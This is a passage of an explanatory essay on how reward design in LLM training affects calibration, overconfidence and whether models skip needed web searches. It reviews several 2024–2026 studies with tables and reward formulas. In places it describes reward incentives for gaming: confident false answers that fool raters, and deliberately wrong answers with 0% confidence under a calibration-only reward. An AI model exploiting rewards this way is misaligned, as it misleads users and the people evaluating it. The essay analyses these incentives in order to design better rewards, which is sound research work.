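Imitation clearly improved calibration the most, but GRPO and DPO also reduced the calibration error slightly, so the experiment does not show them creating overconfidence. The original model had already been through reward-based training. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result. Its GRPO models were 3% more accurate on average than those trained by imitation, but most of their confidence scores stayed close to 100%.

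Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found that confidence rose when they trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with checkable answers. They measured confidence by the probability that the model gave to its whole response, which rose on average from about 88% to over 98%. Across five maths tests, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, but a measure of overconfidence that ignores cases where the model was underconfident also rose, from 0.312 to 0.362. When the model had to state its confidence as a number, however, overconfidence fell from 0.426 to 0.363. A claim that training makes a model overconfident therefore needs to specify the kind of confidence.

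Test scoring also encourages guessing, as Artificial Analysis pointed out. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best policy on a test that gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that are scored this way, including GPQA (scientific knowledge) and SWE-bench (software engineering). This incentive would remain even if raters didn't object to models expressing doubt.

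### From confidence to skipped searches

The experiments behind the first three steps did not measure how often a model searched before and after preference training, so the fourth step is an inference from their findings about confidence and wording. A direct test would give both versions of a model the same search tool and instructions, then compare their miss rates and needless searches.

The closest evidence is a second experiment by Xie, Liu and Yao, in which a system searched whenever a model's confidence in its answer fell below a threshold. They used trivia questions to compare the original Qwen3-4B with the version they had trained by imitation.

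| Threshold | Original model: questions searched | After imitation training: questions searched |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 29.0% | 57.6% |
| 90% | 30.6% | 83.5% |

The original model's confidence was usually close to either 0% or 100%, so changing the threshold made little difference. Even at the 90% threshold, the system searched on only 30.6% of the questions, although the model got 45.8% wrong from memory. If every search had been on a question the model got wrong, the miss rate would still have been 33%. After imitation training, the system searched on 57.6% of the questions at the 70% threshold and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain from always searching.

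This shows that poor calibration can cause skipped searches when a fixed rule decides when to search from the model's confidence, but not that preference training caused the poor calibration or that a model choosing for itself would behave the same way. When a model chooses, other things can matter more than confidence. Whether GPT-4o searched, for instance, was more closely associated with the type of question than with how uncertain other models were about it, and Mistral Small often abstained on news questions without using its search tool.

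Test scoring could even encourage models to search. If a model with a search tool has a 10% chance of being right from memory and an 80% chance after searching, a test that allows searches and rewards only right answers strongly favors searching.

Preference training gives a model much less reason to search when raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an answer from memory has a 50% chance of being right and a searched answer has a 90% chance. Raters give 0 points to answers they know are false and 100 to all others, but they notice only one false answer in ten. Answers from memory would then average 95 points and searched answers 99. If raters took off more than four points because the searched answer was slow or long, preference training would teach the model to skip the search. If they noticed every false answer, searched answers would average 40 points more than answers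 from memory before any such deduction.

In this example, preference training reduces searching without making the model any more confident. So even if the argument is correct that searching falls, greater confidence may not be the cause. Preference training could instead encourage searching if raters like the sources that a searched answer can include.

Two results suggest that preference training doesn't always make models skip more searches. In the 2024 test by Ni and colleagues, ChatGPT judged its own knowledge better than GPT-Instruct did. It was appropriately "certain" or "uncertain" on 57% of the Natural Questions, compared with 52% for GPT-Instruct, and on 69% of the HotpotQA questions, compared with 42%. Ni and colleagues suggest that further training on dialogue may have helped. This is weak evidence about preference training, because both models may have had some and they may differ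 in other ways.

Kim's experiment is more informative because his preference optimization favoured correct search decisions instead of answers people liked, and Qwen then skipped fewer of the searches it needed.

### Changing what training rewards

Kim's result suggests that the problem comes from what developers reward, not from preference training itself. One way to test this is to keep the training algorithm and change the reward.

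Leng and colleagues did so in an experiment that needed no new human ratings. They asked the model to state its confidence, removed that statement, and had the reward model score the rest of the answer. They then adjusted the score:

adjusted reward = *r* + 2(*r* − *a*)(*s* − 0.5)

Here *r* is the answer's score, *a* is a running average of recent scores, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 2. An answer that scores 3 receives 3.8 if the model stated 90% confidence and 2.2 if it stated 10%. An answer that scores 1 receives 0.2 at 90% confidence and 1.8 at 10%, so the model does better by stating low confidence.

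With direct answers, this reward gave Llama a lower calibration error than ordinary preference training on all six sets of questions. On one set of common-sense questions, the error fell from 0.173 to 0.046. Accuracy changed by less than three percentage points on every set. But the adjustment still relies on the reward model's score for the answer, so a convincing false answer would get a higher reward if it were stated with certainty.

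Training on checkable answers avoids that weakness, but if the reward depends on correctness alone, a model loses no reward by claiming 100% confidence. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses rewards that depend on both correctness and stated confidence. The analysis places a correctness-only reward at the overconfident end of a range, and in the paper's experiments the rewards tended to produce the predicted biases.

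A better-calibrated alternative gives 1 − (1 − *c*)² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one, where *c* is the stated confidence. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is:

*p*[1 − (1 − *c*)²] − (1 − *p*)*c*² = 2*pc* − *c*²

The reward is highest when *c* equals *p*, so it favors honesty. Its value is then *p*², which rises with accuracy, so it also favors correct answers.

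Rewarding calibration alone would give a model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. Suppose it lost (1 − *c*)² points for a right answer and *c*² for a wrong one, where *c* is its stated confidence. If it had a 60% chance of being right and stated 60% confidence, it would lose 0.24 points on average. It would lose nothing by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

Ma and colleagues compared three rewards on the same five maths tests, with the model stating its confidence each time:

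| What the reward measured | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| Correctness and calibration combined | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Correctness for the answer, calibration for the confidence statement | 60.8% | 0.128 |

In the third version, the calibration reward affected only how the model learned to write its confidence statement, so it could not interfere with learning to solve the problem. Both changed rewards cut the calibration error by more than 60%, which is strong evidence that reward-based training does not have to produce overconfidence.

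Developers can also penalize false answers. Kalai and colleagues propose giving one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, so that answering pays only if the chance of being right is above *t*. If *t* is 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. The rule concerns abstention, but it also makes searching more attractive. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right from memory and a 90% chance after searching:

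| Choice | Expected score without a penalty | Expected score with a three-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |
| Search, then answer | 0.9 | 0.6 |

With the penalty, searching has a 1.2-point advantage over answering from memory, compared with 0.3 points without it. If training also took off half a point for each search, the model would learn to search only if the penalty was in place.

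Rewarding abstention has a less certain effect on searching. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. A model with a search tool could respond to such a reward by abstaining on questions it could have looked up, as Mistral Small did. To prevent this, the developer would have to reward a successful search more than an abstention.

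In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took a small model that could already search several times while answering a question and trained it further with one of two rewards. The ordinary reward gave one point for a correct final answer. The other gave the point only if the model had also been confident in any search queries it wrote, meaning that it gave every word or word fragment in them a probability above 40%.

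| | Ordinary reward | Reward that also required confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Under-search rate | 42.0% | 34.7% |
| Over-search rate | 21.1% | 19.9% |
| Average accuracy on seven sets of questions | 30.9% | 34.4% |

The under-search rate is the share of unsearched steps that contained an error, so it is more like the share of unsearched answers that are false than like the miss rate. It could have fallen because the model searched more often when it needed to, or because it made fewer mistakes when it didn't search.

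It is also unclear why this reward would discourage skipped searches. It measured the model's confidence in the wording of its query, not in its memory, and a correct answer without a search still earned the full point. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained a model with this reward from the start, it did not learn to search effectively. A hesitant search earned nothing even if it led to the right answer, so the model may have had too little reason to experiment with searching.

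Overall, the evidence suggests that the reward is more to blame than the training method. Changing the reward improved calibration in preference training and in training on checkable answers, and Kim improved search decisions by rewarding them directly. The method still matters when a developer rewards only correct or well-liked answers, because imitation tends to preserve uncertainty that these rewards don't reinforce. Better calibration may also not be enough, since a model can assign low confidence to an answer and still not search. A developer who wants fewer skipped searches therefore has good reason to reward the decision to search as well as calibrated confidence.
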